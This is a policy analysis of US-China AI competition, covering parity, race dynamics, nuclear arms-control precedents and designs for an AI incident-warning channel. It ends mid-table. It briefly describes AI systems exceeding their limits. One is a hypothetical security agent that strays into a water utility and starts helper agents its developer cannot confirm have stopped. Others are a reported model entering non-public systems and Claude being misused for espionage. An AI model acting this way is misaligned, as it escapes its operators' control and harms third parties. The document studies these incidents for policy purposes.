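Chinese laboratories caught up partly by training on the outputs of American models, and American companies are trying to stop them. Qi reports that Anthropic said in February it had linked three Chinese companies to about 24,000 accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. How much those companies gained is unclear. She Zongming argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved after American companies strengthened their defences, so Chinese progress cannot depend entirely on copying.

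Qi worries more that a lead in AI may now help produce the next lead. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, probably mainly because Anthropic was using AI in its own research. The estimate is uncertain, but if it is right and Chinese laboratories cannot match the speedup, they will fall behind even if they work as fast as they ever have.

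If American AI progress sped up, measuring the gap with China in months would understate how much it had widened. Suppose China is seven months behind when American progress speeds up to 1.9 times its old rate, while Chinese progress continues at the old rate. A year later, Chinese models would match American models from only about nine months earlier. But those nine months would contain almost 18 months' worth of progress at the old rate, so the gap in capability would have more than doubled.

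### What would count as parity

Because a single ranking can change in a week, a useful test of parity has to combine several readings. A demanding but reasonable version would have four parts:

1. On private tests that both sides accept, the best Chinese and American models are less than three months apart in coding, hacking and AI research.
2. This lasts at least 18 months.
3. The country with fewer chips can keep up using chips it makes or can reliably buy, without copying the other's models.
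4. The gap in capability, as well as the gap in months, has stopped growing.

The three-month limit is a judgement. It is shorter than both the smallest average gap Epoch AI has recorded over any long period and almost any plausible time for turning a better model into a military advantage. The eighteen-month window is longer than the largest gap since 2023 and would include several generations of models. A six-month window would have been misleading in 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap fell from 15% early in the year to 3% by October, and anyone extending that trend would have expected the two countries to be level by Christmas.

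No measurement from late 2026 meets this test. The two countries could still reach parity by the other route, if both concluded that no plausible lead in AI would let either disarm or coerce the other. No index measures whether they believe this, so the best evidence would be how their governments behave, for example if officials stopped justifying AI policies by the need to win.

### Why closeness can make a race more dangerous

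*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman at Oxford University, uses a model to show why a close race might be worse than a lopsided one. In the model, several teams are trying to build a powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

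Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is "enmity". If e is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it does not care who wins.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable the other is. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can expect (1 − e)s from letting it win. The follower therefore gains by cutting its own safety to overtake the leader, but only down to (1 − e)s. To stay ahead, the leader needs a margin in capability, Δ, at least as large as the difference between s and (1 − e)s, which is es. The most safety it can afford is therefore

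s = Δ / e,

up to a maximum of 1. When the teams are almost level, Δ is close to zero, and so is the chance that the winner's AI is safe.

| Leader's margin (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Chance that the winner's AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% |

The formula also helps explain why people disagree about parity. Equal models reduce Δ, which is dangerous, but a lead that can't be used to dominate anyone reduces e, which is reassuring. The first two rows show what happens when a trailing country catches up while the prize stays decisive. In the last row, the race is equally close but losing is only a mild disappointment, so the leader can be completely safe.

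Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. An accurate, trusted measurement of the gap could therefore make a close race more dangerous. However, teams in the model cannot make agreements, so the model shows only the effect of parity when diplomacy fails. Two governments that learned they were level could use that knowledge to agree on equal limits.

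### The case for a secure lead

American officials mostly argue for an American lead rather than parity. Bessent, for example, wants to keep the lead and credited it with making the 2026 talks possible. Anthropic also favors a lead. It thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped China from evading chip controls and copying American models. It adds that such a lead would strengthen efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety.

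The *Racing to the Precipice* model supports part of this. A country 18 months ahead could spend six months on safety and still finish first, but a country three months ahead could not. A large lead also gives the United States something to offer, such as access to chips or safety methods that China lacks.

But a lead that makes it safe to slow down doesn't force the leader to do so. It also keeps a decisive advantage possible, and an administration that expects to win will find it hard to explain why it should stop. Anthropic also competes with Chinese companies, so it would benefit commercially from the controls it recommends.

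A secure lead probably makes it easier for the leader to be careful on its own. It would help much less in reaching an agreement between the two countries, because China would have to accept a limit while well behind and might prefer to steal or sabotage what it could not match. Locking in a two-year lead would also take several years of tighter controls, during which Beijing would have strong reason to see safety talks as part of the same campaign.

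So far, Washington has not relaxed as the gap has narrowed. After Chinese models improved sharply in July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads. By November the administration had chosen tighter chip restrictions, though it kept talking to Beijing. This single episode is weak evidence, but it fits the fear that a leader whose advantage is shrinking will try harder to protect it.

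### How China negotiates from behind

China has long refused limits that would leave it permanently weaker. In 1963 it denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty as an attempt by the nuclear powers to keep their monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the next year. In 2020, when the Trump administration pressed it to join nuclear talks with Russia, Fu Cong, a senior Chinese arms control official, said China would gladly take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level.

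A more encouraging case came in 1996, when China stopped nuclear testing and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The two countries were nowhere near parity, as China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. But China had finished the tests it needed for a modern deterrent. Beijing seems to care less about parity than about having enough capability before it accepts a freeze.

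Chinese leaders may not be seeking the decisive lead in AI that Americans worry about. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They want to use AI throughout the economy, in manufacturing, health care, research and government services, though the armed forces want it too. If Chan is right, Beijing is already running something like the marathon that RAND recommends to Washington, and learning that a decisive lead is impossible would change American thinking more than Chinese thinking.

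It would also mean that China could have "enough" well before it reached parity. If China could run its factories and hospitals on its own models and was confident that its nuclear forces could survive an attack, it might accept limits on the most advanced systems while still months behind. Chip controls make that harder, because they leave Beijing unsure whether it will have enough computing power even for ordinary uses. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China still had to catch up in high-end chips and in the basic design of AI systems. A freeze in late 2026 would come before China had caught up in either.

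### RAND's Two Moonshots exercise

RAND has tested how Americans might react to the prospect of losing their lead. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of the Two Moonshots exercise, which had a similar format to Robot Insurgency.

The exercise had two turns. In the first, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

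The players first had to decide whether to believe either claim: that China could do it in a year, or that the company had already done it. They wanted the government to be able to judge such claims for itself. Many proposed speeding up American companies through investment, looser energy regulation, and access to sensitive or even classified data.

The players then argued about what would happen to the United States if China built AGI first, and whether the first country to build it would keep its advantage. Those who thought the advantage would last advised more aggressive action, fast enough to bypass the government's usual procedures. They also took more seriously the options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more likely.

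Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hold back Chinese progress or speed up American progress, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach a broad understanding with China.

*Two Moonshots* therefore supports the first half of the argument from parity, since players who doubted that a lead would last were less willing to take risks to get one. It does not show that parity itself calms people down, because China had announced a programme but had not caught up, and by the second turn an American company seemed to be ahead. The prospect of a close race led many players to propose going faster, as *Racing to the Precipice* would predict, while fear of the technology drew others toward an entente.

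### Soviet parity and the agreements of 1972

The nuclear arms race is the best historical test of the argument from parity. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed to put all nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and give up its own programme while the Americans still had their weapons, and it refused. It tested its first bomb in 1949.

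The United States was still far ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit defences against missiles, and Kosygin resisted. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. Talks opened in November 1969, as it was catching up, and in May 1972 President Richard Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements:

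- **The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty** allowed each country to defend only two sites against missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each.
- **The Interim Agreement** froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 on land and up to 710 on submarines. The Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 on land and up to 950 on submarines.

The order of events fits the argument from parity well. The Soviet Union refused limits when it was far behind and accepted them once it was roughly level. Each side could also destroy the other after suffering a first strike, so a few hundred more launchers would have given neither much advantage.

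The ABM Treaty was the more important of the two. Good missile defences might have let one side attack without fearing retaliation, which would have revived the hope of a decisive lead. By agreeing to limit them, the two countries stayed vulnerable to each other, so the treaty protected the parity that had led to it. An equivalent in AI would limit whatever was most likely to give one side a decisive lead, perhaps the use of AI to automate AI research.

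The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads. The United States had already begun to put several warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union soon did the same, and both added thousands of warheads over the next decade. The freeze also did not cover bombers, where the United States was ahead, or improvements in accuracy. The two governments had limited launchers, which satellites could count, and the race moved to things satellites could not count, such as the warheads on each missile. In AI, a cap on large data centres might similarly push both countries to compete through better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect.

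Parity was not the only cause. New satellites let each side check the launcher limits without inspections. The Vietnam War had made Americans tired of military spending, and in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of blocking the American missile-defence system. The Soviet Union also feared that American engineers would build better defences than its own, which gives some support to the view that a secure lead can encourage cooperation. Parity is not always necessary, since the United States was well ahead when the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed in 1963.

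The belief in parity did not last either. By the late 1970s, many Americans believed that Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to destroy most American land-based missiles in a first strike. American submarines would have survived such an attack, so the balance had changed less than they feared. But the belief helped turn American politics against arms control, and the Senate never approved the next agreement, which the two countries signed in 1979.

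AI parity would be even easier to doubt than nuclear parity. Satellites could find missile silos, and a new silo took many months to build, but a laboratory can make a large advance without anyone outside noticing. Extra warheads also largely stopped being useful beyond a certain point, and nobody knows of a similar point for AI capability.

### When parity would be enough

Parity in AI models would justify restraint only if both governments believed that it would last, or that neither could do much with a lead. If both still thought that a lead could be decisive, each would believe that it could win with a little more effort or lose with a little less.

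Parity would make an agreement easier to reach. Two countries at the same level can accept the same limit, which is easier to defend at home than a limit that keeps one of them behind. After the 1972 SALT I agreement set unequal limits on missile launchers, American senators complained so much that Congress asked for equal limits in any future treaty. But without a crisis or a deadline, busy leaders might not pursue an agreement even if parity made one possible.

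In late 2026, American officials think they are ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts disagree about whether their country is catching up. Neither government has much reason to believe in lasting parity between their models. It seems easier for them to come to believe that a lead would be useless, because that depends mainly on nuclear forces both countries already have. Either government could strengthen that belief by making its own nuclear forces harder to disarm. This would lower the stakes of losing the race and reduce the pressure to cut corners, even though it would not close the gap in AI.

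## Setting alert thresholds and warning the other side

An event can move both governments only if both learn of it and interpret it in roughly the same way. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* points out that in July 2026 Hugging Face's staff knew someone had broken into their systems, but learned who only when OpenAI came forward. Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, told the Washington Post that people would have considered the break-in cyberwarfare if a Chinese model had done it.

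Governments may have much less time than Hugging Face had. American and Chinese security experts warned in September that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Their proposals include a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to a week later could become that hotline, but the two governments would also have to settle when and how to use it.

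### From the first sign of trouble to a reply

The United States and China would first have to define a reportable incident. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations from July 2026, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh propose defining it as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Their definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse.

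Under that definition, a government could give a warning before anyone was hurt. Most existing laws apply only after harm occurs. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's AI Act mostly relies on the word "serious". A numerical threshold is easy to apply but excludes smaller incidents, while one rival could read "serious" broadly and the other narrowly. The World Health Organization avoids both problems for a few diseases, such as smallpox, by requiring governments to report every case.

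Next, someone has to decide whether an incident meets the definition. The developer usually sees it first, and SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. An official then has to decide whether to tell a rival government. If that decision needs approval from the president or the Party leadership, the warning may come too late.

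Existing lines are also slow. Elmgren and Koh note that the Defense Telephone Link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. A useful first warning would have to go out before anyone understood the cause, and the sender would correct it later.

The content of the warning should depend on what the other side needs to protect itself. Elmgren and Koh would limit it to technical facts and exclude intelligence and arguments about blame. For a runaway agent, the facts might be which servers it is using, how to recognise it, and whether its developer can stop it. Even those could be sensitive, because if the agent is exploiting an unknown software flaw, describing the flaw would let the other government exploit it too until someone fixes it.

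The person who receives a warning has to understand it and be able to get something done about it. MacCarthy and Schonander want delegations to the AI talks to pair senior officials with technical experts, and a warning channel needs both too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine American bodies or groups of bodies that could contribute, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury, but finds that none is clearly responsible for reducing risks with China. Responsibility is scattered in Beijing too.

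Finally, each side has to know what the other will do after a warning. At a minimum, the receiver could confirm that it received the message, check its own systems, and say when it would reply. EconoTimes reported that Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries share no criteria for when to give notice and no understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack.

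### The escalation framework of Gomez and colleagues

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) made the fullest attempt to set thresholds in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, though they did not focus on the United States and China. To determine which AI incidents require an international response, they compared how public health, nuclear safety, aviation, finance and cybersecurity handle serious incidents, and what the EU AI Act and SB 53 require. From the resulting 27 candidate criteria, they kept those that recurred across several fields, arranged them as eight questions in a flowchart, and tried the flowchart on ten incidents, nearly all from a public database.

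An incident can be classified in three ways. "Escalate" means that governments need to act together, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. The flowchart's questions are separate from its threshold values, so two governments could use the same flowchart with different thresholds.

Suppose a Chinese security company has built an AI agent on an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in a client's network. The agent strays through a shared supplier into the billing system of an American water utility and locks the staff out. It has also started helper agents on rented servers. Water keeps flowing, and the utility restores its billing from a backup the next day. The company orders the agent and its helpers to stop but cannot confirm that the helpers have stopped.

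The incident escalates at the third question, and officials could stop there. The later rows of the table show what would have happened if the company had confirmed within an hour that every helper was off.

| Question | Rule | The water utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help to cause it? | Discard if clearly not; keep if unsure | Yes, the company's logs show it |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | No exclusions proposed | Yes |
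| 3. Has AI given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone stolen a dangerous model, or has the developer lost confirmed control? | Escalate at once, even without harm | Yes, while helpers may be running |
| 4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? | If so, assess them together | None known |
| 5. How severe is the harm, on five levels? | Escalate at Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) | Level 2 (minor) |
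| 6. Has it harmed two or more countries, or does containing its spread require action abroad? | Escalate | No |
| 7. Is there permanent damage with consequences abroad? | Escalate | No, the backup worked |
| 8. Did it nearly cause severe harm, in a way that could happen with other systems? | Alert | Yes, the agent could have reached the pumps |

The damage is the same in both versions, but the developer's ability to show that it has regained control separates an escalation from an alert. Gomez and colleagues borrowed the third question's logic from the smallpox rule, because a developer that detects the theft of its model's weights may never learn what the thief does with them.

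They also tell officials to assume the worst when they don't yet know whether damage is permanent, and to revise the rating later. They divide recovery into four stages: stopping the harm, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology, and restoring whatever society has lost. Officials can judge the first stage within hours, but the last may take years, so a government that waited for a full assessment would wait far too long.

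The flowchart has no question about whether a rival government might mistake the incident for an attack. In the example, American agencies already suspect Chinese state hackers of hiding in infrastructure networks, so Beijing would have good reason to call at once, even if the incident affected only a billing system. A channel between Washington and Beijing probably needs "could they think we did this on purpose?" as a separate trigger, with no minimum level of harm.

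### Patterns of small incidents

The fourth question is for incidents that look harmless one at a time. Gomez and colleagues link incidents that share a cause and fall within a set period:

- **About 30 days** if they involve the same model, software or training data.
- **About 60 days** if different systems fail in similar settings or among similar users.
- **About 90 days** if unrelated models show the same behaviour, because the reports come from separate companies and take longer to connect.

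Officials then add up the harm and rate the total. If four utilities lost their billing systems within a month, the combined harm might reach Level 4, even though each loss was minor.

In the tests, this rule caught the sexualised images of people that xAI's chatbot Grok produced without their consent in January 2026, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. But when Gomez and colleagues applied the scale's numerical descriptions strictly, the images did not reach Level 4 in any single category. The escalation therefore depended partly on judgement, and two governments that distrust each other are likely to disagree about such judgements.

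Some harms have no clear beginning or end, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on vulnerable users. If every case triggered an alert, the alerts would be constant. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate only when losses exceed a set tolerance. Under this approach, an abnormal change in the rate of harm would trigger an alert.

The pattern rule only works for someone who can see all the incidents. EconoTimes reported in November that an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June. That was within 90 days of the Hugging Face break-in, so the rule would probably have linked the two, but an official who knew only about Hugging Face in July could not have done so. Gomez and Machado conclude in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that such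 triggers require shared definitions and data from many developers. One company can track its own model's failures, but only a central body could spot the same behaviour in American and Chinese models, and the two countries have no such body.

Of the ten test incidents, five were escalated, two ended as alerts and three were discarded. Two of the results show that a general framework fits the US-China rivalry poorly. One clear escalation was a campaign in which hackers used Anthropic's Claude for espionage. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state group, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept a warning about its own spies. One discarded incident was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets, which had the highest estimated severity of the ten. The testers discarded it because they followed existing laws that exclude military systems, although the framework itself proposes no exclusions.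 A military near-miss between the United States and China would be left out for the same reason, so another channel would have to cover it.

### Three designs for the United States and China

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, an IAPS report by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue modeled on the 1998 maritime agreement, with its regular meetings, working groups and special sessions. Godek and Elmgren conclude from the agreement's history that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides get something practical from attending.

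After the 2001 collision near Hainan, more than five months passed before officers used the agreement to hold a special meeting in Guam. In the dialogue that Godek and Elmgren propose, the two countries would set up the notification procedures that the agreement lacked. They would also write shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange routine information, and review incidents afterwards.

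Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary channel dedicated to urgent notices, with no enforceable commitments. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) draws on the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow and on a 1971 agreement in which they promised to tell each other about nuclear accidents and some planned missile launches. In one of his examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and American officers want China to know that whatever the drone does next is unintended.

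| | Godek and Elmgren | Elmgren and Koh | Ruhl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Standing dialogue with subgroups | Dedicated channel with three tiers of use | New hotline, or an agreement to use existing ones |
| Scope | Definitions, routine exchange, notification and review | Urgent incidents that threaten both sides; no clearly hostile state acts | Civilian and military incidents, possibly also notice of major training runs and new military AI systems |
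| Staffing | Appointed representatives, with technical, industry and cybersecurity members | One option: the State Department with CAISI, and China's Foreign Ministry with its internet regulator | Leaders at the highest level; no host named |
| Military | Included, through subgroups and existing defence channels | Kept out of the lead | Included |

Ruhl's proposal, which includes notice of major training runs, is the most ambitious in scope. Such notice would show each government the other's progress, which neither seems ready to share in late 2026. Ruhl made the proposal when American companies had to report such runs to the US government.

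The sharpest disagreement is over the role of the armed forces. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because China often cuts military contacts first when relations sour. Godek and Elmgren would adapt defence channels for physical AI incidents, such as a stray drone, and include both soldiers and civilians in their cybersecurity subgroups. A civilian channel is probably easier to keep open, but if a commercial AI agent accidentally entered a military network, a diplomat would receive the warning and have minutes to get it to a commander. Elmgren and Koh point to the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center as a partial solution, since its director is a State Department official and its deputy is a serving military officer.

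The two IAPS designs share an author and complement each other. Participants in the dialogue could write the definitions and look for patterns that develop slowly, and the channel could carry the urgent messages.

### What the governments have said about the 2026 channel

Bessent described each country promptly warning the other about its own models, which is closest to Elmgren and Koh's design. The channel was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Five days later, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. The Shenzhen summit does not appear to have settled these points.

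In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and so lowers the risk of accidental escalation. Bessent gave much the same reason in September, when he called for moving "from opaque to more transparency". Lonergan cautions against treating the arrangement as arms control, since it has no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development.

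His wording could leave a gap, because a duty to report incidents with one's own models helps only if the owner knows what its model has done. Hugging Face knew it was under attack but didn't know whose attack it was. In a case like that, the victim's government would need to be able to ask the other government "is this yours?", and the other government would need to check with its companies before answering. Neither government has said whether the channel will carry questions as well as warnings.

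Staffing is just as undecided. Treasury and trade officials have run the talks so far, but the Treasury would be an odd choice to monitor runaway software around the clock. Analysts at Tsinghua CISS suggest basing definitions on the three categories in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that many governments support: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, and systemic risks. The first two overlap with what Elmgren and Koh would cover, but systemic risks mostly develop too slowly for an alert.

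China has at least begun to prepare at home. Elmgren and Koh report that its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. They admit that domestic incident reporting is immature in both countries, but they would start building the channel anyway because waiting for good reporting could take too long.

### Too many alarms

Even a fairly accurate threshold can overwhelm the people who read the notices with false alarms. Suppose 10,000 minor AI failures and two dangerous ones happen in a year. A rule that flags both dangerous failures and only 1% of the minor ones would produce 102 notices, 100 of them about minor failures. The first sign of trouble would be slower and more formulaic replies as the number of notices rises.

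Elmgren and Koh would handle this with tiers, so that routine matters are never reported as emergencies. The tiers would be based on a distinction that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. The tolerance rule would help with common failures. Raising the threshold is the easiest remedy but also the riskiest, since it would also remove early warnings of problems that have caused little confirmed harm.

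### Silence from fear of blame

A government that expects a warning to bring sanctions or ridicule will be tempted to delay giving one. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the 1986 Chernobyl disaster until two days after the explosion, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. The signs of a similar silence about AI would be that one government kept learning of the other's incidents from journalists or its own defenders, and that the channel carried only what was already public.

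Civil aviation has the best-tested remedy. Under international rules, investigators look into accidents and serious near misses to prevent the next one, and they do this separately from any decision about who is liable. Elmgren and Koh's ban on attribution would do something similar for AI. A short list of events that governments must always report would also help, because sending a notice would then be routine and wouldn't look like an admission of fault. But neither remedy applies to the company that saw the incident first. If the company fears its own regulator or its customers, it may not tell its government, which would then have nothing to pass on.

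### Calls that nobody answers

China has left American calls unanswered in several crises, and ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* suggests that an AI hotline might also go unused. But Ruhl notes that the defence line was reportedly used in 2020 to reassure Chinese commanders who feared an American attack. Signs of trouble would probably appear before a crisis, such as an unanswered test message or a routine exchange that one side cancels over an unrelated dispute.

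Elmgren and Koh's remedy is to keep the channel busy with regular, non-emergency messages and to house it in civilian agencies. Many people cite as a precedent the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987 and which still operate around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, thinks the model could work if Trump and Xi avoid its limitations. One limitation is that much of the centres' traffic came from arms treaties. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it stopped sending the notices the treaty required, though it said it would keep announcing missile launches under an older agreement. An AI channel has no treaty to generate daily traffic, so the two governments would have to create some.

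Channels with civilian hosts can also be suspended over political disputes. After Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, China suspended climate talks along with its military contacts. Elmgren and Koh accept that political shocks can disrupt any channel between the two countries.

### Alerts that spy or mislead

A government could use the channel to learn things it doesn't need to know. It might answer a warning with questions about how the model was trained, or report a fake incident to see how quickly the other side reacts and which agencies get involved. Questions that have nothing to do with containing the incident would be a sign of this. A standard form with fixed fields, which Elmgren and Koh recommend to make the two sides' reports compatible, would make such questions easier to spot and refuse. Kyle Chan suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

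Deception is harder to deal with. A state could attack a power grid and report a malfunction, or send a false alarm to distract defenders. ChinaTalk cites the 2015 promise by Xi and President Barack Obama not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. It was unenforceable because it depended on intent, and neither side trusted the other to judge that. A claim that an incident was an accident has the same weakness. The receiver would have something to check if the warning listed the servers an agent is using and stated when the developer will shut them down.

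Godek and Elmgren's reviews after each incident would let the two sides compare past notices with what their own investigators found. The victim might discover a false notice only months later, too late to help in that crisis, but would then know how much to trust the next one. The first few warnings would have no such record behind them, so the two governments would be wise to start with small incidents, where neither would gain much by lying.

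## Turning an event into an agreement that holds

Even after Washington and Beijing both know about an event and roughly agree on what happened, they have to act before people lose interest. Negotiations usually take longer than the alarm lasts, so what the two governments can agree on depends heavily on what someone has already drafted.

### Why alarm fades

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to American environmental problems rose and fell. After an alarming event, people want action and think a solution is close. Once they learn what the solution would cost and who would pay, they lose interest and turn to a newer problem. The political scientist John Kingdon later found that officials and campaigners often have proposals ready before a problem appears, and push them when a crisis briefly makes change possible.

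Limits on AI would probably follow the same course. A company that stands to lose from a limit will lobby against it for years, while most frightened people go back to their lives. Investigators also find complications, so an event can look less clear after three months than after three days.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) criticises governments for preparing mainly for a small number of predicted threats. It argues that states need to know well in advance who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. Negotiators can likewise draft a few diplomatic responses in advance that would each fit many events, including some that no one foresaw.

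### Chernobyl and the conventions of 1986

On 26 April 1986 an explosion destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The authorities evacuated the nearest town the next day but warned no other country. Moscow issued a statement of a few sentences on 28 April, after Sweden had detected the radiation and asked about it. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not speak about the accident in public until 14 May.

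A week after that speech, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, called for two new treaties. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's member states adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

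The experts could work quickly because they started from existing IAEA guidelines. According to *The IAEA Emergency Response System*, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, prompted the agency to issue guidelines for exchanging information and cooperating in an emergency. Watanabe recounts in *Multilateral conventions* that by 1985 the agency had published one set on mutual assistance and another on which events to report. The IAEA offered the assistance guidelines both as a basis for regional agreements and as terms that could be "readily agreed to" by two states during an accident.

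The Convention on Early Notification applies to accidents that may spread radiation across a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The state where the accident happened must tell the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. It must then supply what it knows about the time, place and assumed cause of the accident, the radiation released, the weather, and its protective measures. Every member must also name a contact point available at all hours. Under the Convention on Assistance, a state can ask any other member for help, and that member must promptly say whether it can provide any. The requesting state normally directs the work on its own territory.

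Both conventions leave a lot out. The notification convention sets no deadline in hours, no numerical radiation threshold, and no penalty for a state that stays silent. Reporting other accidents, including those involving nuclear weapons, is voluntary, though the five nuclear-weapon states said they would do it. Neither convention sets safety standards for reactors or makes a state pay for damage abroad. Governments did not adopt a general treaty on reactor safety until 1994.

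The contrast between five months and eight years supports drafting early, but it also reflects cost, since warning the neighbours is much cheaper than rebuilding reactors. The conventions also helped an industry that most of these governments wanted to keep. One delegate told the September session that Chernobyl had dealt nuclear energy a "near-fatal blow", according to the IAEA's record. Chernobyl led to agreements on warning and mutual aid, which resemble the incident channel, so it is poor evidence that a shock would produce a cap on AI development.

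Chernobyl also shows that a government can become more open after a bad start. In August, Soviet specialists went to Vienna and gave a long and open account of the accident. Hungary thanked Moscow for the account the next month, according to IAEA records.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The closest the United States and China have come to negotiated restraint in a related field is a promise about hacking. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with breaking into companies such as US Steel. In June 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had copied files from its personnel office, and it eventually put the number of people affected at more than 21 million. The director of national intelligence called China the leading suspect.

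President Obama had signed an order that April allowing sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from their hacking. In late August, weeks before Xi's state visit, American newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing to sanction Chinese firms. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington for several days of talks, and on 25 September the two presidents announced a deal.

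Each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, set up a hotline for problems with those requests, and hold ministerial talks twice a year. The deal did not cover spying for national security, so the theft of the personnel files would not have broken it.

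Intrusions then seemed to fall sharply. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that network break-ins by groups it suspected of working from China had dropped by about 90% in two years. There are several explanations:

- **The threat of sanctions.** The steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, when sanctions looked likely.
- **Exposure.** The decline began in mid-2014, soon after the indictments and more than a year before the deal.
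- **Reform of the Chinese military.** Xi was tightening control over the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which made it riskier for military hackers to steal for private clients.
- **Better hiding.** Civilian intelligence agencies and their contractors took over some of the work and were harder to catch, and FireEye could count only what it detected.

These explanations can all be partly true. Xi probably wanted fewer careless hackers anyway, and the threat of sanctions gave him a reason to act sooner. The Trump administration and China reaffirmed the promise in October 2017. A year later, during the trade war, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the deal's limits, and prosecutors soon charged two men they linked to Chinese state security. China denied the accusations.

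The promise may have had some effect for two or three years. It was easy for the United States to make, because American officials said their agencies did not steal for companies. China promised to stop something it had never admitted doing. The two governments agreed on no way to count violations, and whether a theft broke the promise depended on the thief's intent, which outsiders could rarely prove. An AI agreement with the same gaps would probably weaken in the same way once relations soured.

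### Four responses to draft in advance

The right response depends on what an event reveals, so each draft needs a description of the evidence that would bring it into use.

| Response | When it fits | What both sides would promise | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|---|
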